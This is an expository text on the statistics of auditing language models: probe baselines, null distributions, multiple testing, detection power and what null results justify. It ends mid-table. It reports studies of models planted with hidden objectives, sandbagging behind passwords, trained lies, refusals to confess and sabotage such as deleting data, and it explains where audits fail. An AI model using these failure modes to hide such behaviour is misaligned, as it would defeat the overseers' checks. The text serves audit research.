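High scores warrant as much suspicion as low ones. To find out whether a model has memorized certain texts, an auditor can train a probe to separate them from texts the model has not seen. WikiMIA, a standard benchmark for this task, uses Wikipedia articles about events before the model's training cutoff as the seen texts and articles about later events as the unseen ones. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) trained a classifier to separate the two groups using features such as length, punctuation and letter sequences, without running the audited model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two groups, was about 0.855.

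Articles from different years mention different people and events, and a probe on activations can use those differences too, so a good score on WikiMIA is not evidence of memorization. The first six combinations of model and text source in the benchmark audit by Shihab and colleagues had the same fault, and a classifier that used only the text reached an AUC of 0.95. In their cleaner test, which used random halves of a single source, the classifier's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.54.

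The baseline for such a probe should be how well seen and unseen texts can be told apart from the texts alone, not chance. Memorization is a fact about the model, so only separation beyond that baseline can be evidence of it. Braun cites an earlier activation probe by Liu and colleagues that had an AUC of 0.70 on WikiMIA. It had AUCs of 0.54 and 0.52 on models whose developers had added benchmark questions to the training data once or twice, where the seen and unseen questions did not differ in date. The comparison is rough because the models and texts were different, but it suggests that much of the 0.70 came from the articles' dates.

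The same check changes the interpretation of the logic problems. Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained a probe on the conclusions alone, although a conclusion's validity depends on its premises. The probe still had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the full problems. Negated sentences often sound odd, so the probe could detect many invalid conclusions from their wording. On conclusions that merely swapped who did what to whom, the AUC was only 0.592 without premises but 0.915 with the full problems. The result on those conclusions is much better evidence that the model had computed whether the conclusion followed.

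In another experiment, the models wrote their own conclusions and a probe predicted which ones were correct. Ten visible features of the conclusions, including length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probe. These small models often failed by writing fragments, which made many of their errors easy to spot without looking inside the model.

A single cue in the prompt can produce a perfect score. A probe for whether a model believes it is being monitored had an AUC of 1.00, but the prompts marked the two conditions with a tag about the user's subscription. Deleting the tag reduced the AUC to 0.50, while deleting a random passage of the same length left it at 0.88. The probe therefore depended on the tag, but the model may still have had a belief about monitoring. The tag was the model's only clue about monitoring, so even a perfect probe for that belief would have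 failed without it. A better test would describe the same two conditions in other words and check whether the probe still works.

### When an audit should refuse a verdict

Subtracting the text-only classifier's accuracy from the probe's does not reliably fix this. In Braun's simulations, which had no memorization, the false-alarm rate was 3% with 96 text features and 99% with 1,200. The extra features made the text-only classifier harder to train and lowered its accuracy from 0.652 to 0.570, so the probe appeared to detect information that was not in the text.

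It is safer to choose comparable groups of texts from the start and to stop if they turn out not to be comparable. Braun's procedure gives no verdict when a text-only classifier can separate the groups. This happened in two of six audits, both on WikiMIA, although their test statistics were significant. The models may well have memorized some of those articles, but the test could not distinguish the effect of memorization from that of the difference in dates.

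This check can also produce a misleading null result. If the auditor accepts her texts whenever the text-only classifier is not significantly better than chance, a small sample will usually pass, however different the groups are. Shihab and colleagues therefore required the upper confidence limit for the classifier's AUC to be no higher than 0.55. One combination that had passed their earlier check failed this one, with an upper limit of 0.579. Under this stricter rule, the auditor needs enough texts to show that any difference between the groups is small.

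### Measuring the null distribution

Even with comparable texts, the auditor needs to know how much her score varies when there is no signal. The earlier formula for σ₀, the spread of the AUC, assumes she trained the probe on other data. Many researchers instead use cross-validation, in which each of five probes is trained on four-fifths of the sentences and used to score the remaining fifth. To measure how this affects the false-alarm rate, Hai and Li replaced the activations with random noise and ran their entire procedure up to 1,000 times in each of several settings.

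The early version of their analysis treated five splits of the same sentences as independent, so it took the standard deviation of the average result to be σ₀/√5. But most of the chance variation in a result comes from the sentences, which were the same in every split. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate was therefore set at 1.645σ₀/√5, or 0.74σ₀. If the average actually varies as much as a single result, with a standard deviation of about 1.2σ₀, that threshold is only 0.61 standard deviations above chance. Noise would exceed it 27% of the time, close to the rate they measured.

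| Spread assumed for the null | False alarms at a nominal 5% | With duplicated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| σ₀/√5 | 22–32% | 37% |
| σ₀ | 6.7–11% | 22% |
| 1.4σ₀ | 1.7–4.1% | 12% |

σ₀ is also too small because of cross-validation. Any two of the five probes share three-quarters of their training sentences, so their errors are related. This widened the measured spread by a factor of 1.17 to 1.31. Hai and Li chose a factor of 1.4 to leave a margin, which raises the decision threshold for 300 sentences from an AUC of 0.555 to 0.577.

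The factor of 1.4 depends on the procedure and the texts. The last column of the table is for a sample of 1,000 sentences drawn from a pool of 680, so some sentences appeared more than once. The spread there was 1.92σ₀, and even the corrected test gave too many false alarms. An auditor who uses a different procedure or has near-duplicate texts would have to repeat the simulation for her own case.

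Braun found a similar error in a more elaborate test. Its statistic subtracts a baseline that Braun estimated by splitting the unseen texts into two groups, but the null distribution treated this baseline as exact. In an audit of a model trained on known benchmark questions, one of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075. Braun re-estimated the baseline with eight different splits and found that it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the null distribution. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. The result was also suspicious because it came from questions the model had seen 7 times, while tests on questions it had seen 50 times found nothing significant.

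### Shuffled labels and control tasks

An auditor can often measure the null distribution on her own data by shuffling the labels. She randomly reassigns "woman" and "man" among the sentences, trains a new probe, records its AUC, and repeats this many times. If k of B shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If four of 199 label shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is 5/200, or 2.5%. The real labels count as one of the 200 arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero.

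The auditor has to retrain the probe each time she shuffles the labels, because much of the variation comes from training. In Braun's simulations, keeping the trained probe and resampling only the test items gave false-alarm rates of up to 8.7%, compared with 2 to 2.5% for shuffling and retraining. Retraining can be slow, but ridge regression makes it much faster. Its predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, and most of the calculation doesn't involve the labels, so that part only has to be done once. After a setup of a few seconds, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds, compared with an estimated 1.9 hours for training each probe from scratch.

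The shuffle also has to preserve any groups in the data. If 300 sentences are 60 originals with four paraphrases each, and all five versions share a label, only 60 labels are independent. Shuffling the 300 labels separately would make the null distribution too narrow. Shuffling also cannot correct for a difference between the texts in the two labeled groups. On WikiMIA, the real labels separate older articles from newer ones and shuffled labels do not, so the p-value would be tiny even for a model that had memorized nothing.

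Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, test how much a probe can learn by itself. In their version, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A flexible probe can memorize these labels and do well on new sentences that contain the same words. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe gets 97% on the real task and 95% on the control, its high score may come more from memorization than from the model's representations. Braun uses a simpler version, with a random label for each item, to catch programming errors. A probe that succeeds on those labels must have had access to information from the test data.

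### Many tests and decoys

In Hai and Li's noise experiments, a set of 24 tests using uncorrected σ₀ produced at least one false alarm 83 to 95% of the time. With the factor of 1.4 and a per-test false-alarm rate of 5%/24, that fell to 3% or less.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests, which makes even one false alarm unlikely but also discards many real signals. The Benjamini–Hochberg method aims to limit the average share of false alarms among the reported results. For m tests and a limit q, the auditor sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, and reports the first k results. With 20 tests and a limit of 5%, the first three cutoffs are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007 and all the others are above 0.05, she reports three results. With Bonferroni,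 she would report only the first.

When Hai and Li varied the share of marked sentences, 162 of 216 measurements passed the test with the factor of 1.4. Benjamini–Hochberg kept 159 of them and Bonferroni kept 109. Most of the 53 that Bonferroni dropped were probably real, because the researchers had put marked sentences into those collections themselves.

Searching for the best layer of a model is also a form of multiple testing. Heidari and colleagues report that each of their six models had a layer with an AUC above 0.7. With 200 prompts, the best of 50 independent useless probes would have an AUC of about 0.59 on average. The search alone could easily explain a best layer of 0.59, but it is unlikely to explain their result.

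*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) uses decoys to decide which patterns in a model's errors to report. In its main example, a model had to find codes in tables and got 58 of 160 answers wrong. The auditor has a list of yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as whether the answer requires a long chain of lookups, and compares the error rates of questions with and without each property. The paper's procedure, JANUS, makes a decoy by shuffling one property's yes and no labels among the questions. The decoy applies to as many questions as the original property but has no real connection to the errors.

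JANUS then sets a single threshold for the difference in error rates. Suppose there are 10 properties and 200 decoys, and that six properties and 12 decoys exceed the threshold. Since 6% of the decoys pass, about 0.6 of the 10 properties would be expected to pass by chance. That is 10% of the six that passed, the most JANUS allows. JANUS confirms a property only if, in a separate set of questions, the difference has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points. In this example it confirmed six properties. Five of them involved long lookup chains, on which the model was wrong 65% of the time, compared with 7.5% on short ones.

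Repantis and colleagues counted false reports by shuffling the errors, which broke any connection between properties and errors, and then running the procedure again. They did this 50,000 times for the table questions and for samples from two public benchmarks. The last three columns show how often at least one false pattern passed.

| Audit | Properties | Decoys | JANUS, first stage | JANUS, confirmed | Benjamini–Hochberg, confirmed |
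|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table questions | 10 | 200 | 11.0% | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 100 | 9.9% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 100 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 1.4% |

JANUS does worst on LongBench v2 because it has only 100 decoys for 41 properties. If none of the properties matters, the largest of the 141 differences is about equally likely to belong to any property or decoy, so a property comes first about 41/141, or 29%, of the time. That property then passes, because no decoy reached the same value and so the estimated number of false reports is zero. The measured rate is lower, at 23%, probably because many of the properties overlap. With 1,000 decoys, the first-stage rate fell to about 10% and the rate of confirmed false patterns to 3.7%.

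With the same 10% limit and the same check on separate questions, Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same six properties in the table questions. Neither method confirmed any in the two public benchmarks. In these audits, decoys confirmed no property that a standard correction missed, and they gave more false reports.

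## Measuring the limit with planted cases

Shuffled labels and decoys measure how often an audit reports a property that is absent. To measure how often it misses one that is present, an auditor needs cases known to have the property, usually because someone planted it. Someone else trains a hidden behaviour into some models, and the auditor runs her whole audit without knowing which ones. The share of planted cases she finds is a direct estimate of her power. This estimate includes losses that the formulas leave out, such as those from a badly set threshold or a misread clue. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a clean assessment before a model's release is evidence of safety only if the assessment reliably detects misalignment.

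### Yes-or-no controls and detection curves

The matched pairs in Hai and Li's audit were a yes-or-no control. They showed the auditor that her method could work, but not how few marked sentences it needed. To find out, she would have to plant the signal at several strengths, repeat the audit many times at each, and plot the share of audits that detected the signal against its strength.

The earlier formulas for the AUC test predict the shape of this detection curve. With 300 held-out sentences and well-separated groups, she should detect gender about 9% of the time when 1% of the sentences are marked, 22% at 3%, 80% at 8.7% and 96% at 12%. The matched pairs correspond to 100% marked sentences, well past the point where the curve flattens, so they cannot show where her detection limit lies.

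Each point on the curve takes many planted cases. If an auditor finds 16 of 20, her true power could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, while 160 of 200 narrows the range to between 74% and 85%. A perfect score on a few cases also proves little. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, including the promotion of a fictional dessert brand. Their tool, which breaks activations into interpretable features, found features naming the planted objective in all six cases. Applying the formula for clean runs to these successes rules out only a power below 61%. The researchers also compared prompts that brought out the objective with prompts that did not, and an auditor who did not know the objective could not have chosen those prompts so well.

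A control is also useful when the audit fails it, because the failure can expose a fault in the detection rule. *SteerCheck* (2026), which audits experiments that alter a model's activations, has 24 test cases, 18 with a planted effect and 6 without. The original detection rule found only 6 of the 18. A revised rule found all 18 and gave no false alarms on the other 6, but these were the same cases that had exposed the original rule's fault, so the researchers would need new cases to measure the revised rule's power.

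### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people cannot repeat the same investigation, because they remember the answer. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them run every audit 16 times.

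The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of the same language model. Two versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from made-up documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a milder method for one version of each pair and a stricter one for the other. The agent could chat with a model and, in most runs, use one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct.

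| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Choosing how the model's answer begins, having it write the user's messages, or having it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Choosing how answers begin, with a second model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Having it continue plain text, with the same help | 58.0% |
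| Summaries of simulated conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. With the stricter training, the tools lowered it by three or four percentage points, partly because noisy tools led the agent to follow false leads. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have.

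The agent also left good tools unused. It never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, and the success rate rose only when a second model wrote the prompts. These figures therefore depend on the agent as well as the tools, and a more capable agent might succeed more often with the same tools.

AuditBench does not measure false alarms in its main results, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent always submits ten guesses. An agent that gave the same ten guesses every time would succeed on 40 of the 56 models if those guesses matched ten of the 14 behaviours. This is an extreme case, since the real agent did not have the list. But some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, are common faults that an auditor might well guess about any model, and measuring how often that happens would require models with no planted behaviour.

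### Underperformance and decoys

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own auditing game to study models that deliberately do badly on tests, which could hide a dangerous ability from an evaluator (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, some of them clean, and another had to work out which were underperforming.

Two of the five models deliberately hid abilities. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many kinds of test unless the prompt contained a password, and Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The rules required each to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test when given its password, which proved that it had the ability. The other three models were harmless decoys. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages, and Yew was a small public model with extra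 layers that only made it look bigger.

In 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the auditors classified one of the five correctly. They caught Oak, missed Cedar and flagged all three decoys. They wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. With another 80 hours and permission to train, they caught Cedar and cleared Maple but lost confidence in Oak, so they got two out of five right, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

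The auditors' most telling mistake was Yew. They had an unaltered copy of the same small model as a trusted reference, but they put the probability that Yew was underperforming at 95%, because they expected more from a model that appeared so much larger. (The rules rewarded confident answers, so they may have exaggerated.)

Taylor and colleagues tried ten methods, some only after the game had ended. Reading transcripts, varying the prompts and having the model write the user's messages did not help detect Cedar, which made the same kinds of mistakes as a weaker model. Probes for deception gave high scores on Cedar across many tests, but they also gave high scores to double negatives, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them. Probes for underperformance would have been about as useful as the deception probes. Adding noise to the activations and breaking them into features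 gave some promising results, but the researchers tried these methods after they had learned the answers.

Training a model on one correct solution to a test worked best. It restored the full performance of both underperforming models, although the auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges during the game. It also raised Baobab's score on a set of science questions by ten points, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming. Training on solutions to other tests worked only on Cedar, which underperformed broadly. Training the models not to refuse requests had no effect.

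Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to give a detection rate. But in a practice game with simpler models, the auditors had raised no false alarms on three clean models that lacked distracting habits. An audit's false-alarm rate depends heavily on the choice of clean models.

### Planted advantages of known size

*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) simulated an audit for leaked benchmark questions and planted a property at a series of measured strengths, which neither AuditBench nor the game did. The audit gives a model each published question and two rewritten versions with the same answer. If the model has memorized the published wording, it should do better on that version.

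The researchers took real results from five models, changed the outcomes on randomly chosen questions to create an advantage of a given size, and simulated 4,000 audits for each combination of settings. They tested two rules for reporting a detection. The simple rule requires the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the versions to exclude zero. The stricter rule also requires this difference to exceed the one on control questions that have never been public, by a margin that allows for sampling error plus two percentage points. This is because rewritten questions may be slightly harder. The table gives the detection rates for school mathematics problems.

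| Rule | Questions | Control questions | 5-point advantage | 10-point advantage | 20-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | none | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Simple | 200 | none | 56% | 95% | 100% |
| Simple | 400 | none | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Strict | 200 | 60 | 0% | 5% | 58% |
| Strict | 200 | 200 | 1% | 13% | 91% |
| Strict | 800 | 200 | 6% | 58% | 100% |

The jump between 100 and 200 questions comes mostly from the rule, because Opoku and Banahene use a very cautious interval for audits with fewer than 200 questions. This interval makes no assumption about how the differences vary. With 100 questions, it extends 27 points either side of the estimate regardless of the data, so the audit can hardly detect anything.

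With 200 questions, a ten-point advantage is almost always significant under the simple rule, but the strict rule reports it in only 5% of audits. When there is no advantage, the strict rule gives a false alarm at most 0.4% of the time. An auditor who can accept more false alarms could relax the strict rule. Otherwise, she needs more control questions as well as more benchmark questions, because uncertainty about the controls accounts for much of the margin.

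The simulations plant an advantage that the audit can detect, but a real leak may produce very little of that advantage. Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on 100 of the published mathematics problems, four times each. Compared with accuracy on problems that were not leaked, the models' accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on rewritten versions the models had never seen. The audit measures only the difference between these two gains, about six points. At that ratio, a leak would have to raise accuracy on the leaked wording by about 40 points to produce the ten-point advantage in the table. One model gained 18 points on the leaked problems but did slightly better on the rewritten ones, so the audit would have found nothing suspicious.

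In another experiment, Opoku and Banahene failed to plant the leak. They trained a model on multiple-choice science questions followed by the letter of the correct answer, but their scoring method compared the probabilities of the answers' full text. The model mostly learned to favour whichever answer came first, and its accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. They had decided beforehand to count the experiment only if the leak raised accuracy by at least five points relative to other questions, so they discarded it. Without that check, they could have concluded that their test had missed the leak, when in fact they had failed to plant it.

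When they trained on the full text of the answers instead, accuracy rose by 49 points on the leaked questions and 51 on the rewritten ones. The audit could not see this leak either, because the rewritten questions kept the original answer options. (They ran this experiment despite an earlier commitment to stop, and they invite sceptical readers to discount it.)

### Does the model believe what it denies?

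It is hard to check whether a planted lie is really a lie. A model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It may now represent the sky as green, or it may just have learned to produce the sentence. In either case, a lie detector should not flag the statement, but the experimenter would count this as a miss. If half of the supposed lies in a test were not lies, a perfect detector would flag only 50% of them and have a balanced accuracy of 75%. A detector that does well on such a test may be responding to something other than lying, such as a side effect of the training.

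In *Did you lie?*, a 2026 study from the AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving surveyed seven families of publicly available test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then built 13 models that write out their reasoning before answering. Some, for instance, assume the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only responses in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

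The researchers had trained the models on examples of such reasoning, so they also looked for the belief in unfamiliar tasks, such as translating into French a sentence whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Models built on the newer of two base models used the planted gender 78% of the time, and those built on the older one did so 60% of the time. An earlier test model whose user was supposed to be female had assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

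Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that use activations or answer probabilities, first on models prompted to lie and then on the trained models. The table gives median results.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
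| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe on the answer had an accuracy of 0.52, little better than chance, despite an AUC of 0.75. The researchers had set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves with an AUC of 0.75, a threshold with 1% false alarms gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.54, while the best threshold gives 0.68. The strict threshold could therefore explain much of the drop in accuracy, but not the drop in AUC.

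Training was only one cause of that drop. The probe on the answer and the unrelated questions also did poorly when the researchers prompted ordinary models to hide the user's gender, so those two detectors seem to be bad at catching this kind of lie whether it comes from training or prompting. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted models, which suggests that training did weaken its signal.

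A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This result is partly circular, because the researchers had already removed responses whose reasoning did not reveal the belief. The circularity is hard to avoid, because an experimenter has to detect a lie somehow to prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says. Lies that leave no trace therefore cannot be included in the test.

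### Confirming that there is a trace

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, avoids this difficulty by planting a known change. He altered the activations of eight language models while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked them whether anything in their computation had changed. In sham trials, he asked the same question without altering anything. In the largest experiment, with 11,216 pairs of trials on two models, the models' answers had an AUC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

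The models may have failed to report the change because it had no lasting effect on their activations, or because the experiment could not register a correct report. Ferrara tested both explanations. For the two models in the largest experiment, he trained linear probes to distinguish altered from unaltered activations. The probes correctly classified 95.8% and 75.0% of held-out trials, and none of 200 label shuffles for either model did as well. In later layers, closer to the model's answer, the probes made no errors on 48 held-out trials. He also trained a copy of one model to report such changes. It identified all 100 altered trials and gave no false alarms in 100 sham trials.

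In those two models, the activations contained the information, but the answers did not reflect it. One of the two always answered that nothing had changed, but it gave lower confidence when something had, and its confidence distinguished the two cases with an AUC of 0.647. As with the logic problems in the previous section, a graded output contained information that the yes-or-no answer did not. Ferrara did not run the probes on the other six models, so their null results are harder to interpret.

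He also calculated the largest effect consistent with the data. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, put the advantage over chance below 0.11 percentage points of AUC at the 5% level. That bound accounts only for random variation. When he counted unreadable answers as reports of no change instead of dropping them, a related measure of discrimination changed sign and became about 31 times as large. It still gave no sign that the models could detect the alteration, but the bound is less precise than it looks.

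### Do planted cases resemble natural ones?

The main objection to all these studies is that a planted property may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself. An auditor who finds 80% of planted loyalties might find a much smaller or a larger share of natural ones.

There are good reasons to expect planted properties to be easier to find than natural faults. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on a narrow topic changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, whereas a natural fault might be more diffuse. Underperformance that depends on a password may also be easier to remove by training than underperformance that serves a goal of the model's own. But planted properties may also be harder to find in some cases, because the team that built Cedar tried to defeat the auditors, which nobody does when a fault arises by accident. The AI Security Institute's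 summary of the game, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, suggests that a genuinely deceptive model would probably have to reason about when to underperform, and that this might make it easier to catch.

The way researchers plant a property matters. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

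In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) suspected that some of this variation comes from damage done by training. A "model organism" is the usual term for a model with a planted property. They examined 80 published models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule for decisions such as when to buy a car. Their chat quality had dropped to 86% of the original model's. When asked to explain a decision, a model might give no reason, because its training had rewarded only "yes" or "no".

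Wang and colleagues retrained models on the same rules with a method that compares preferred and rejected answers, and the models regained much of their lost ability. One auditing tool, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, tended to improve most at recovering the rule in the models whose general abilities had improved most. In a second collection, of 19 models, the same tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). For this tool, tests on damaged models understated what an audit could find.

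A third experiment shows that the effect can go the other way. Wang and colleagues planted medical biases in 163 models, such as a tendency to choose lower doses for Asian patients. Among models with this dosing bias, the activations of those that kept more of their medical knowledge contained more clues to the bias (rank correlation 0.49). But among models biased towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, the activations of those that were better at general chat contained fewer clues (−0.40). An auditor therefore cannot correct for unrealistic training by adjusting all her detection rates in one direction. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the damage caused the differences.

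Some researchers recommend keeping planted models close to the original, for example by averaging the two models' weights. In one case they could undo a fifth of the change from training without making the bias less frequent. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models that have learned the same behaviour in many different ways, since nobody knows which way is most realistic. This gives the auditor a range of detection rates instead of one. Neither approach fully answers the objection that planted cases may differ from natural ones, because researchers have no collection of highly capable, naturally misaligned models to check whether natural cases fall inside the range.

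Some developers now test their own audits on planted cases. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026) describes a blind test of a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage its work, for instance by deleting data, and a human auditor with automated help examined them alongside two harmless models. Even a perfect score on these five models would be compatible with a power as low as 37% and a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. The saboteurs were also easy to catch, because Anthropic had not trained them to hide their sabotage or evade the audit. In AuditBench, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training against confessing.

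## What a null result entitles an auditor to say

Suppose an auditor tests a probe on 1,000 held-out sentences, half about women and half about men, and measures an AUC of 0.51. Her decision threshold is 0.530, so this is a null result. She might make one of four statements, each of which needs different premises: that she found no evidence of gender information, that her audit was underpowered, that any effect is smaller than some figure, or that the model has no gender information.

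An auditor can report that "no evidence was found" if her test was valid and she set its threshold in advance. This leaves open how likely she was to find anything. Researchers often claim more than this. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, reports that about half of scientific papers wrongly present non-significant results as showing no effect. Repeating a weak study may not help. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, criticise projects that counted two non-significant results as a successful replication, because researchers can almost always get that outcome by keeping their samples small.

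An audit can be underpowered only for an effect of a particular size. With 1,000 sentences, the auditor had an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC of 0.545 but only a 29% chance of detecting one of 0.52. She has to say which effect size matters and know her power to detect it, either from a formula or from planted cases.

An auditor needs a confidence bound to say that the effect is smaller than X. Adding 1.645 standard deviations to her reading gives an upper limit of 0.540 with 95% confidence. This limit assumes that the sentences are independent and that her standard deviation is correct, and it applies only to this probe on similar text.

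Without a further assumption, no finite audit can establish that a property is absent. A true AUC of 0.5001 would produce almost the same readings as one of 0.5, and the activations could also hold gender information in a form that this probe cannot use. Similarly, a behaviour could be too rare to appear in however many runs the auditor collects. *Making 'null effects' informative* notes that no statistical procedure can confirm a difference of exactly zero without measuring the whole population.

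To conclude that the behaviour is absent, she has to rule out these cases by assumption. She might argue that a secret loyalty would be useless to whoever planted it unless it showed in at least 1% of runs. A thousand clean runs would then be convincing, because a model with a loyalty that common would pass all thousand in only about one in 23,000 audits. But the clean runs do not test the assumption.

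### How much a null should change belief

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and an audit has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 20%. It gives a null result for 80 of the models with the behaviour and 855 of the 900 without it. Of these 935 models, 8.6% have the behaviour, so the null has barely reduced the original 10%. With 95% power, the audit would miss only five models, and the share would fall to 5/860, or about 0.6%. In general,

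odds after a null = odds before × (1 − power) / (1 − a)

| Power | Odds multiplied by | Probability after a null, from 10% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 8.6% | 46% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 5.5% | 34% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 2.3% | 17% |
| 95% | 0.053 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.011 | 0.1% | 1% |

Some published tests fall in the top rows of the table. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test whether a change to a prompt alters a model's answers. They sample several answers to each version and check whether answers to different versions are less alike than answers to the same version. With an allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, power on eight models ranged from 2% to 23%. Even at 23% power, a null result would lower the probability of an effect only from 10% to 8.3%.

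The formula also requires the auditor to decide what the behaviour would look like if it were present. Suppose half of all loyalties are strong, with a 95% chance of detection, and half are weak, with a 20% chance. Her average power is 57.5%, and a null result lowers the probability of a loyalty from 10% to 4.7%. If the model does have a loyalty, there is now a 94% chance that it is weak.

When audits are independent, the likelihood ratios of their null results multiply. Null results from three audits with 50% power each would lower the probability that a model has a loyalty from 10% to 1.6%. But if all three audits use the same prompts and would miss the same loyalties, the second and third add little evidence.

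### Why power needs a named effect

After a null result, some researchers calculate power by treating the measured effect as the true one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 applied journals recommending such calculations after an experiment. They show that this "observed power" depends only on the p-value, so it adds no information. In a simple one-sided test at the 5% level, a p-value of exactly 5% always gives an observed power of 50%, and any higher p-value gives less.

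Observed power can also make weaker evidence of absence look stronger. With 1,000 sentences, an AUC of 0.525 has an observed power of 39%, and an AUC of 0.505 has an observed power of 9%. An auditor who believed that higher power makes a null result more convincing would take 0.525 as the better evidence of absence, although it is closer to a detection.

Hoenig and Heisey also warn against assuming that the true effect must be smaller than one the study could probably have detected. The auditor's detection limit is an AUC of 0.545 at 80% power. If she measures 0.525, her 95% upper limit is 0.555, so she cannot rule out a true AUC of 0.545. She could rule it out if she measured 0.495, because her upper limit would then be 0.525. The detection limit is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on her results.

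The odds formula loses the same information, because it averages over every reading below the threshold. For a true AUC of 0.545, it multiplies the odds by 0.21 whichever of those readings the auditor got. But a reading of 0.525 is about 1.4 times as likely if the true AUC is 0.545 as if it is 0.5, so this null result slightly favours the property. A reading of 0.495 is about 43 times as likely if the true AUC is 0.5 as if it is 0.545. An auditor who has the reading should use it instead of the average.

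An auditor who does not want to commit to one alternative can use a Bayes factor, which averages over a range of effects that seemed plausible beforehand. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) tests whether position effects distort the results of a benchmark for sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user). For one model's free-form answers, the measured effect was 0.7 percentage points on 196 items, and the data were about 12 times as likely with no effect as under the alternatives. Halsey cites a convention that treats a factor of 10 as strong evidence. The auditor still has to multiply the Bayes factor by the prior odds to get the posterior odds, and the factor depends on which alternatives she included.

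### Equivalence tests

To support a claim that an effect is small, a researcher can assume that it is large and check whether the data contradict this. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends doing this with two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses the largest effect that she would consider negligible in either direction.

Suppose a regulator has decided that a probe's AUC is negligible if it lies between 0.45 and 0.55. (The lower bound matters because a probe can also rank items backwards.) The auditor measures 0.51 on 1,000 sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.018. If the true AUC were 0.55, the probability of a reading this low would be 1.4%. If it were 0.45, the probability of a reading this high would be 0.05%. Both are below 5%, so she can conclude that the AUC lies within the regulator's bounds. She would reach the same decision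 by checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits inside them.

| Sentences | Measured AUC | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
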